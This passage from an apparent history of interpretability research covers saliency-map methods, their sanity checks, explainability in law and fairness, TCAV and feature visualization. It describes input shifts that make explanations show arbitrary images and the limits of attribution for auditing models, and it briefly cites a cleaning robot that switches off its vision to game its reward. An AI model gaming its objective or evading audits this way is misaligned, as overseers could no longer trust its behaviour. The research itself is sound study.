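Completeness determines the attribution only when there is a single input. With more inputs it fixes just the total, so a method that gave the whole total to one corner pixel would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two serious methods disagree. The output is the smaller of two inputs, which have baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3, so the output is 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the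 path from the baseline. An older method from economics averages over both orders in which the inputs could change, and assigns half to each. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either.

The shares also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a share of zero because it does not differ from the baseline, even if the network recognised a panda by its black patches. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients was the only suitable method. They give four sets of properties that do single it out within a class of attribution methods.

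Sundararajan and colleagues said integrated gradients was for debugging networks, extracting rules from them and helping users, for example by showing an eye specialist which parts of a scan had led to a diagnosis. They also used it to find a fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Atoms of the same type received identical attributions even when they were bonded to different neighbours, because a weakness in the network's design made it treat them as the same. They acknowledged that they had not addressed how inputs interact or "the logic employed by the network". Integrated gradients cannot reveal that logic, because implementation invariance requires it to give the same answer for any two networks that compute the same outputs, even if their internal steps are entirely different.

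### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether maps stay the same when nothing about the network's decisions has changed. They took a network trained on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The second network had the same weights. Only the constants in its first layer differed, by exactly enough to cancel the shift:

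$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

Here $m$ is the shift and the $b$'s are the constants. Suppose a neuron's only input is a pixel with a value of 0.5, its weight is 2 and its constant is 0. It computes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1. After a shift of −1, the pixel is −0.5 and the new constant is 0 − 2 × (−1) = 2, so the neuron computes 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1 again. Everything later in the network therefore stays the same. The two networks made identical predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%.

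The gradient in the small example is 2 before and after the shift, so a gradient map does not change. Gradient times input changes from 2 × 0.5 = 1 to 2 × (−0.5) = −1, although the neuron's output is the same. In the experiment, gradients and guided backpropagation likewise produced identical maps for the two networks, and gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline, which moves with the shift, but failed with a baseline of zeros, which stays fixed.

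Kindermans and colleagues then used shifts that varied from pixel to pixel. A checkerboard pattern made integrated gradients with the black baseline fail too. They also worked backwards from a hand-drawn cat to find a shift that would make the cat appear in the explanation. The network still classified the digit correctly, but the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients showed a cat.

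Someone who controls how data enters a network could therefore make some explanations show almost anything. A viewer would notice a cat in a picture of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues were less sure that anyone would notice the equivalent in a language or audio model. They conceded that standardising the data to undo the shift would protect many of the methods from this particular manipulation. They still considered saliency maps valuable for building intuition.

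### Random weights and random labels

A network's parameters hold everything it has learned from its training data. If they are replaced with random numbers, the network's accuracy collapses, and a saliency map that reflects what it learned should change a great deal. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They randomized networks one layer at a time, starting from the output, and measured the rank correlation between each new map and the original. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They reported that random networks produced maps similar to those of trained ones.

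In June 2018, two of the inventors of integrated gradients objected in *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). They traced the result for their method to two choices in the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had dropped the minus signs, which made evidence for a label look the same as evidence against it. They had also included black pixels in the comparison. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each of them zero whatever the weights are, so any two such maps will agree on most of the image.

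Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digit images. With the signs dropped and all pixels included, the correlation stayed close to 1. It fell to about 0.4 when they left out the black pixels, and to zero when they used all the pixels but kept the signs. They explained the 0.4 by noting that integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel's own brightness, so two maps made from the same image with purely random gradients still correlate at about 0.42. Any such map therefore partly reproduces the image. They concluded that the workshop paper had not proved the maps untrustworthy, but did not claim to have proved them trustworthy.

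The full study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), came out that October. It reported results with and without the signs of the maps' values, and used further measures of visual similarity. The researchers randomized the weights of Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, in 17 stages, and also tested smaller networks on digits and pictures of clothing.

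"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also included a second test, which trained a new network on images with shuffled labels. The labels now had nothing to do with the images, so the network could only memorise them. It got over 95% of its training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map for this network should look quite different from a map for one that learned to recognise digits. The paper compared the test to giving CT scans random diagnoses. If an explanation stayed the same, it could not have been about the link between the scan and the correct diagnosis.

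The table compares these results with those of Kindermans and colleagues. A good map stays the same in the shift test, because the network's decisions do not change, but it changes in the other two tests.

| Method | Uniform shift of the input | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same map: passes | Large change: passes | Large change: passes |
| Grad-CAM | Not tested | Large change: passes | Map changes and breaks up: passes |
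| Guided backpropagation | Same map: passes | Almost no change: fails | Some change, but the map still covers the digit plausibly: fails |
| Gradient times input | Different map: fails | Signs change, outline of the object stays: mixed | Signs change, outline stays: mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on the baseline | Signs change, outline stays: mixed | Signs change, outline stays: mixed |

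Guided Grad-CAM failed along with guided backpropagation, which supplies its fine detail. Neither study tested LIME or Fong and Vedaldi's method.

The mixed results support both sides of the earlier argument. As Sundararajan and Taly had said, the numbers in an integrated gradients map do depend on the weights once the signs are included. But a person looking at the map could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomization, and might well accept the map as a sensible explanation. Sundararajan and Taly had themselves pointed out that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers.

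Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that draws the outlines in an image. An edge detector needs no training and uses no classifier, yet its output looks much like a guided backpropagation map. Given an image of a bird, it outlines the bird, which will reassure a viewer who expects the network to have relied on the bird. It would also pass the uniform shift test, because subtracting 1 from every pixel doesn't move the edges. A method can therefore look reliable in that test because it depends so little on the network.

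The failures have partial explanations. When a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the input's shape survives even if the gradient is random, especially in digit images with large black areas. An image network's architecture also contributes, because even with random weights its small repeated detectors respond differently at edges than in uniform areas. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation seems to partly reconstruct the input image. That would fit a 2016 finding by Selvaraju and colleagues that the method's maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly the same.

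### Whether the tasks were to blame

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the random-weights test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that a trained network and a random one might produce similar maps because similar maps are correct for the images used. A digit image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network probably will too. Many photographs in the standard collection likewise have one centred object. A method could therefore fail the test mostly because of the choice of task.

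They proposed averaging the comparison over several tasks that could use the same image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

$S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a random network. The last factor is the probability that the image comes from task $t$. The original test is the special case with only the ordinary task.

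Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map would show. In one they removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which digits were incomplete. In another they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In a third they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them, in this case the espresso, determined the label. In all three, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the second and third, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the correct object.

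This is good evidence that guided backpropagation does not ignore the network entirely, but it is a weaker defence of the method in ordinary use. Yona and Greenfeld agree that the method's maps hardly change on the standard digit task, and most people who want an explanation have ordinary images and do not know the correct map in advance. Much of Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists of example maps that the reader judges by eye. They concluded more generally that the test may be too weak to show which method is better, since both methods pass it when it uses suitable tasks. They did not dispute the test's basic principle, that a map for debugging a model has to depend on the model.

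Later papers kept using the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes changes to gradient times input and a related method that make their maps much more sensitive to random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass was sensitive to randomization, which supports the view that guided backpropagation's modification was the problem. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer version of the test to a newer kind of image network.

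### Consequences for safety work

Some people at the time counted attribution as safety research. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) covers integrated gradients alongside verification, testing and adversarial attacks. The funding is less clear evidence. Adebayo worked on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) during a residency at Google. By the time of a follow-up, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), he had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which also funded work on AI risk. A fellowship supports a person rather than a particular paper, so it does not settle how to classify either one.

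The failures matter a lot to anyone who wants to check a model for dangerous behaviour. If a model has learned to rely on the wrong thing, the fault is in its weights, and a map that looks the same with random weights cannot reveal it. If a classifier relied on the snow in a photograph of a husky, for example, such a map might still outline the dog and persuade a reviewer that the classifier had recognised the animal. Without the map, the reviewer would at least know that they had not yet found out what the classifier relied on.

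The tests did not discredit attribution as a whole. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both randomization tests, and LIME's explanations could hardly be independent of the weights, since LIME works entirely from the outputs the weights produce. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a stepping stone towards better evaluation, not "a verdict on existing methods".

However, passing the random-weights test does not show that a map is meaningful, because a program that turned a network's weights into random-looking speckle would also pass. Even an accurate map shows only which parts of one input mattered for one output. It can show that the classifier used the bottom of the photograph, but a person has to recognise the snow there. (TCAV, another method of the period, scores named concepts instead of pixels.) A model that misbehaves only in rare situations may also produce reasonable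 maps for every image an auditor tries. Attribution could therefore help an operator question a particular decision, as Mallah's landscape had suggested, but it was much less suited to verifying what a system is trying to do, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had wanted to do.

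## Explainability as a question of fairness, law and usability, 2016 to 2019

Attribution was best suited to questioning a particular decision, and many people wanted explanations for that purpose. Software was already helping courts, banks and hospitals make decisions about people, and some of those decisions were wrong. On this view, interpretability was a matter of fairness, law and usability. It would help loan applicants, defendants, patients and machine operators, and the case for it did not depend on any beliefs about future AI.

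*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) listed harms that had already happened, including people wrongly denied parole. During the 2018 California wildfires, a company's secret model rated the air as good when other models showed it was dangerous and residents were finding ash on their cars.

Lipton described a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. Those patients had died less often in the data because doctors had treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had kept their risk low. Ordinary accuracy tests could not reveal this danger, since the model's predictions were correct for the hospitals that supplied the data.

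Researchers with these concerns had their own meetings. A workshop series called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning began in 2014, and a full conference with a similar name followed in February 2018.

### When someone deserves an explanation

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, asked when society already expects people to explain their decisions. They were a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, mostly at Harvard. Explanations take time, they pointed out, and a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They found three conditions that usually hold when someone has to explain a decision:

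- the decision affects another person;
- it would be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, for example because the victim could get compensation;
- there is some reason to suspect a mistake.

A woman whose bank refuses her a loan without checking her credit report has grounds to demand an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued that, to be useful in law, an explanation must answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases ended differently. They thought AI systems could generally provide such answers, though sometimes at considerable cost, and recommended holding these systems to the same standard as people for the time being.

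Discrimination can be hard to spot without an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, simulated a lender whose white and non-white applicants all had a 95% chance of repaying. The lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for repayment was above 90%. In samples of 500 people, it refused every non-white applicant when non-white people made up less than 30% of the sample. With 450 white people and 50 others, for example, the standard formula puts the lower ends at about 93% and 89%, so the lender refuses the smaller group only because it has less data about them.

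### The dispute over a right to explanation

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

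Goodman and Flaxman argued that the regulation would "effectively create" a right to explanation. They wrote that an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could check whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. Companies had a strong reason to pay attention because fines could reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater. Goodman and Flaxman saw neural networks as perhaps the biggest challenge and asked what hope there was of explaining the weights of a deep network.

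The legal basis for this right was weak. The regulation's preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but Goodman and Flaxman acknowledged that the preamble is not law. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi responded in a 2017 paper, arguing that no such right existed. Both sides included researchers at Oxford. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019) summarises the case against the right: people had to show significant consequences, could ask only after the decision, and had to opt out of automated decisions explicitly.

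Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, repeated that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation. Even if it did, the right would cover only decisions made entirely by machine, so a bank might avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. They still thought companies should give explanations, and proposed counterfactual explanations, which avoided most of the technical difficulty. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. For example, a refused applicant with an income of £30,000 would learn that she would have got the loan with £45,000. There may be several such changes, and the smallest is not always the most helpful, because some things are harder for a person to change than others.

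An explanation of an automated decision can help someone understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time. A company can produce such an explanation by trying different inputs, without learning how its model works internally. The legal case for explanation is therefore a weaker reason to study the insides of neural networks than it first appears.

### DARPA's programme for users

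The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was concerned with soldiers and analysts. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency formulated the programme in 2015, and the research ran for four years, from 2017 to 2021. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), gave the example of an intelligence analyst who needs to know why software has recommended some activity for further investigation. Someone testing an autonomous vehicle likewise needs to understand its decisions before choosing how to use it on later missions.

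DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation that persuades an analyst to accept a bad recommendation makes things worse. The call suggested three broad strategies. Researchers could change neural networks to learn features that were easier to explain, use other kinds of model that were easier to understand from the start, or treat any model as a black box and fit a simpler one to its behaviour. LIME was the agency's example of the last strategy, and Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of network layers were an example of early progress on the first.

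Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the agency chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because it was interested in the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied what makes an explanation satisfying. The evaluation plan compared users who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and included an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The measures were users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their task performance and whether they trusted the system when they should.

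By this standard, an accurate picture of the input that most activates a neuron is of little use if it doesn't help anyone do a job. DARPA's call excluded research unrelated to explaining AI, and gave priority to explaining models to end users. Its aims overlapped with safety in one respect, because DARPA also wanted operators to understand how an autonomous system would behave in future and perhaps how to correct its mistakes. But operators would use this knowledge to decide when to rely on the machine, and the programme was not about giving the machine the right goals.

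### Objectives that leave something out

Lipton thought many papers called their methods interpretable without saying what interpretability was for. He found five purposes in the literature: trust, discovering causes, coping with unfamiliar situations, giving people useful information, and fair or ethical decisions. He questioned some of them. If trusting a model only means expecting it to perform well, evidence of its accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. But someone might trust a crime forecast to be accurate without trusting it to account for racial bias in its data.

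According to Lipton, people ask for interpretability when the objective a model was trained on differs from what matters in use. An employer, for example, wants hiring decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but ethics and legality are hard to express as numbers for a computer to maximise. People then look at the model's reasons to check for what the objective left out.

He also divided transparency into three kinds. A person might be able to work through the whole model in a reasonable time, say what each part means, or prove something about how training will turn out. Simple models are not always more transparent. A linear formula with a huge number of inputs can be harder to work through than a small neural network. Even a small formula can be misleading, because the weight on vaccination when predicting flu may be positive or negative depending on whether age is also an input.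 This supports Muehlhauser's doubts, in MIRI's 2013 post, about judging transparency by a model's type.

Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argued that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, meaning that people have not managed to state the whole problem in a form that a computer can optimise. One of their cases is safety, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Another is what they call mismatched objectives. A clinical system might be built to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment.

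This second case closely resembles the wrong objectives in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, such as the reward that leads a cleaning robot to switch off its own vision. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited that paper for safety. They cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter, which contains the example of the racially biased mortgage algorithm, for non-discrimination. Their paper, one of the best known on interpretability for users, therefore drew on AI risk writing for both topics. It did not discuss machines more intelligent than people, and it gave the coming European law as the reason for urgency.

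Doshi-Velez and Kim did not think that every system needed explaining. Aircraft collision avoidance can do without explanations, they wrote, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly enough to trust the system. For other cases they proposed three levels of evaluation:

1. **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task, such as diagnosing a disease, and researchers measure whether explanations help them.
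2. **Human-grounded:** ordinary people do a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation.
3. **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers score the explanation by a formal stand-in for quality, such as the size of a decision tree.

The first level gives the strongest evidence and requires the most resources. The study in which graduate students looked at LIME's explanations of wolves and huskies belongs roughly to the second, and the random-weights test of saliency maps comes closest to the third. The scheme was hard to apply to advanced AI because no such system existed to test on the real task. Claims about the safety of advanced AI could rest only on simpler tasks and formal proxies, and Doshi-Velez and Kim treated the relation between those and real applications as an open problem.

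### Testing a network for a named concept

Been Kim also led the development of Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) aimed to let people with little knowledge of machine learning test a network for concepts such as "striped".

To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" label, a user collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The computer runs all of them through the network and records the activations in one hidden layer. It then finds a flat boundary that separates the two groups of activations as well as possible. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector, $v$. For each zebra photograph, the computer calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly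 in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's list of activations for photograph $x$, and $\nabla h$ is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to them. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, the gradient is (2, 1) and the striped direction is (0.6, 0.8). Then $S$ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so becoming more "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive:

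$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra photographs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra photographs}}$$

Any set of pictures gives a direction, but that direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a result only if the scores differed reliably from 0.5. The score counts a tiny positive effect the same as a large one.

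The TCAV researchers tested their method on networks for which they had a good idea of the right answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with captions of varying reliability. A network might learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and they found out which by removing the captions and measuring accuracy again. For the two labels they reported, cab and cucumber, the TCAV scores closely matched these results.

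Kim and colleagues then showed 50 online workers saliency maps from two of the networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers answered correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This adds to the evidence against saliency maps, since people misread even those from integrated gradients, one of the better-behaved methods. The experiment is weaker as a comparison with TCAV, because the workers did not have to interpret TCAV scores.

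TCAV also revealed apparent biases in widely used image networks, including a strong connection between the concept "female" and the label "apron". A network that graded eye disease in diabetics often rated mild cases as more severe than they were, and TCAV showed that a sign of more serious disease was influencing its grade for those cases. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance. *Building Blocks* similarly suggested that people might correct a model's reasons as well as its answers.

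Kim and colleagues gave both practical and ethical motives for TCAV. They cited Goodman and Flaxman on the growing demand for explainable machine learning, and wrote that interpretability helps ensure that models "reflect our values". They used code from Olah and Alexander Mordvintsev, two of the *Building Blocks* researchers, and thanked Olah for an early look at related work. Justin Gilmer, a member of their team, had been the acting editor for *Building Blocks* and worked on the sanity checks of saliency maps. Classifying TCAV under fairness and *Building Blocks* under alignment would therefore separate researchers who shared code and ideas.

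TCAV can test only for concepts that the user thinks of and can illustrate with examples, so it would be little help to safety researchers looking for a dangerous tendency that nobody had imagined.

### Replacing the black box

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought much of this research addressed the wrong problem. In a 2018 paper, published in a journal in 2019, she argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

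Rudin used "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, the first would be unnecessary. If it agrees with the first 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user may not know which. The second model can also predict the first's output well while using different information. Rudin gave the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted its scores with a simple formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that it might depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

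She also compared COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information, with a list of rules that a computer had learned from data:

- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest;
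- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from one Florida county, the two made errors at similar rates. The longer questionnaire also adds a risk of typos. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, the chance of at least one typo in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

The computer found the rules by minimising the sum of the error rate and a penalty for length:

$$\min_f\left(\frac{\text{number of mistakes}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}\right)$$

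Here $n$ is the number of people in the data. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, though it took less than a minute for the Florida data.

Rudin especially criticized a chart in DARPA's call that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose. The chart had no units and came from no data. Gunning and Aha printed a version of it in 2019 and described it as notional. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and understanding the results led to better data and more accurate models. She suggested a rule against using black boxes for certain important decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

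Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and convictions. She accepted that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where neural networks had made large gains, but she thought some of it could be built into those networks. Nobody had three simple rules that could replace a network like GoogLeNet. Her advice resembles Muehlhauser's suggestion to invest in transparent methods, though she was concerned with courts and hospitals that could already choose a different model.

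Her objection to second models also applies more directly to LIME than to research on a network's own weights. But a readable account of millions of weights has to leave most of them out, and can mislead for the same reason.

### Shared meetings and separate labels

Finale Doshi-Velez and Dario Amodei were among the invited speakers at a 2017 NIPS workshop called *Transparent and interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments*. In the abstract for her talk, *The Role of Explanation in Holding AIs Accountable* (2017), Doshi-Velez said she would discuss healthcare and then accountability under the law. The programme lists Amodei's talk (2017) without a title. His invitation suggests that the organisers saw his work as relevant to theirs, but it is not evidence that he regarded interpretability as alignment research. Another speaker, Suchi Saria, called her talk *Is interpretability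 and explainability enough for safe and reliable decision making?* (2017).

"Safety critical" is an ordinary engineering term for systems such as medical devices, and does not imply concern about superintelligence. The organisers of the conference's symposium on interpretable machine learning used "safe AI" in a similarly practical way. Their announcement gave the example of self-driving cars, whose rare but serious mistakes people need to understand. They also arranged a debate, which turned to whether anyone needed interpretability at all.

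Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote yearly reports on the conference in which she sorted its events into near-term and long-term safety. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) put a workshop on interpretable machine learning and a symposium on machine learning and the law under near-term safety. Her list of papers relevant to long-term safety was mostly about how an agent can learn what people want. It also included a paper Lipton co-wrote on teaching an agent to avoid repeating catastrophic mistakes. Lipton gave her feedback on the report.

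Krakovna sorted the next year's events in much the same way in *Deep Safety* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute republished. She listed the symposium debate under near-term safety, alongside Kate Crawford's keynote on fairness, and called the debate "somewhat sloppy but entertaining". But her own talk at the symposium was about how interpretability could also help with long-term safety, for instance by showing whether an agent represents its own off-switch.

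Her reports are one person's highlights and were not meant to be complete, but they show how much depends on whether one classifies events, researchers or individual works. Someone who used her labels to classify whole events would leave the 2017 symposium out of long-term safety, along with her own talk there. Lipton would count as a long-term safety researcher under her 2016 list of papers because of his work on catastrophic mistakes, even though he is much better known for his paper on interpretability.

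## Feature visualization at Google and on Distill, 2015 to 2018

In feature visualization, a researcher picks a neuron and a computer generates an image that activates it strongly. The image may show something nobody had thought to look for, whereas TCAV tests a network for concepts the user already has in mind. Researchers in Montreal described the method in 2009, and between 2015 and 2018 a group at Google got it to work well on large image classifiers. Most of what the two groups wrote about it concerned understanding networks, finding faults in them or making art. Alignment came up only in a few passages of *Building Blocks*, in March 2018.

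### Making an image from noise

Researchers can investigate what a neuron responds to by searching a collection of photographs for the ones that activate it most. But *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that it is hard to know how many photographs to keep, what they have in common and which part of each one matters. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a neuron that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch and may be detecting either the bird or the branch.

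Erhan and colleagues therefore had the computer make a new image:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho}\; a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation for image $x$, and $x^*$ is the image with the highest activation. The condition $\|x\| = \rho$ fixes the overall size of the pixel values, since otherwise the computer could often raise the activation just by making those values more extreme. The procedure has five steps:

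1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and compute how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Rescale the pixel values to the average size found in the training images.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

The third step is gradient ascent:

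$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_t}$$

The number $\epsilon$ sets the step size. If it is 0.01 and the gradient is 2 at one pixel and −1 at another, the first pixel rises by 0.02 and the second falls by 0.01. Training uses nearly the same calculation to change the weights, which stay fixed here. A gradient saliency map shows this kind of gradient once, for one photograph, while feature visualization follows the gradient for many steps.

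Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. They started from nine random images for each neuron and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. The pattern for one neuron also mostly left the others inactive. With 20-pixel-wide patches, however, the different starting images no longer led to a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture for each higher-layer neuron as images got larger.

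They wanted to help researchers understand how and why deep networks work. They likened their approach to the way neuroscientists study single brain cells, and they hoped to compare their networks with the visual cortex. They did not discuss users, fairness or the risks of AI.

### Dumbbells with arms

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, brought the method to a wide audience. Olah was an intern at the time. The three researchers started from random noise and gradually adjusted it towards an image the network would label, for example, "banana". This did not work well until they also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in photographs.

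The researchers suggested such pictures as one way to check what a network has learned. People train a network on examples and hope that it learns what matters, for instance that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, and ignores what doesn't, such as the fork's colour. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

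This fault is much like that of the husky classifier that relied on snow. Feature visualization revealed the dumbbell fault without any photograph. LIME explains a classifier's prediction for a particular photograph, so a user would find the fault only by trying photographs with arms in them.

The pictures suggest that arms counted towards "dumbbell", but they don't show that the network needed arms, because gradient ascent adds whatever raises the score. Photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor would have tested this, but the post does not report such a test. Nguyen and colleagues did run a follow-up test in another case. They generated images that led a captioning program to output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images showed branches but no birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the program still reported a bird.

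Most people who saw the 2015 post probably remember its other use of gradient ascent, later known as DeepDream. The computer starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever one layer already responds to. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each round makes it more birdlike, until there is a detailed bird in the sky. According to Google's 2018 announcement, the released code grew into a small art movement. In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues listed four uses for their techniques: understanding how networks classify images, improving their design, checking what they have learned, and perhaps giving artists a new tool. Checking what networks have learned is relevant to safety, but they presented the dumbbells as a training mishap to correct and did not mention danger.

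Other researchers worked on the same problem with similar aims. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Jason Yosinski and colleagues released software that showed a network's activations live as the user moved in front of a webcam. They said the software helped people build intuitions about how these networks work.

In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for Google and argued that people should base their concerns on real machine-learning research. His first *Distill* article on feature visualization came out 17 months later, so unfamiliarity with AI safety cannot explain why that article makes no safety argument.

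### Why the images need constraints

That article was *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. It opens with "a growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans", but does not explain who needs this or why. The three thank Dario Amodei, among many others, for comments and support, and mention neither safety nor alignment. Most of the article is about how to produce good images from GoogLeNet.

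Without constraints, gradient ascent on a large network produces an image full of fine, meaningless static that activates the neuron strongly. This can happen because many tiny changes add up. Suppose, for example, that an image has 100,000 pixel values and the gradient at each is either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing every value by 0.02 in the direction of its gradient raises the activation by about 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 2, though each change is almost invisible and together they need not form a recognizable image. The same process, started from a photograph, can produce an adversarial example, such as a slightly altered picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich".

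Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why the static forms. They thought it came partly from how networks like GoogLeNet shrink their layers, by skipping positions and combining neighbouring activations. These steps leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it is computed backwards through the network.

The usual remedy is regularization, which means adding a penalty or constraint that favours more natural images:

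$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

$R(x)$ is the penalty. Researchers had tried many versions, and the article groups them into three families.

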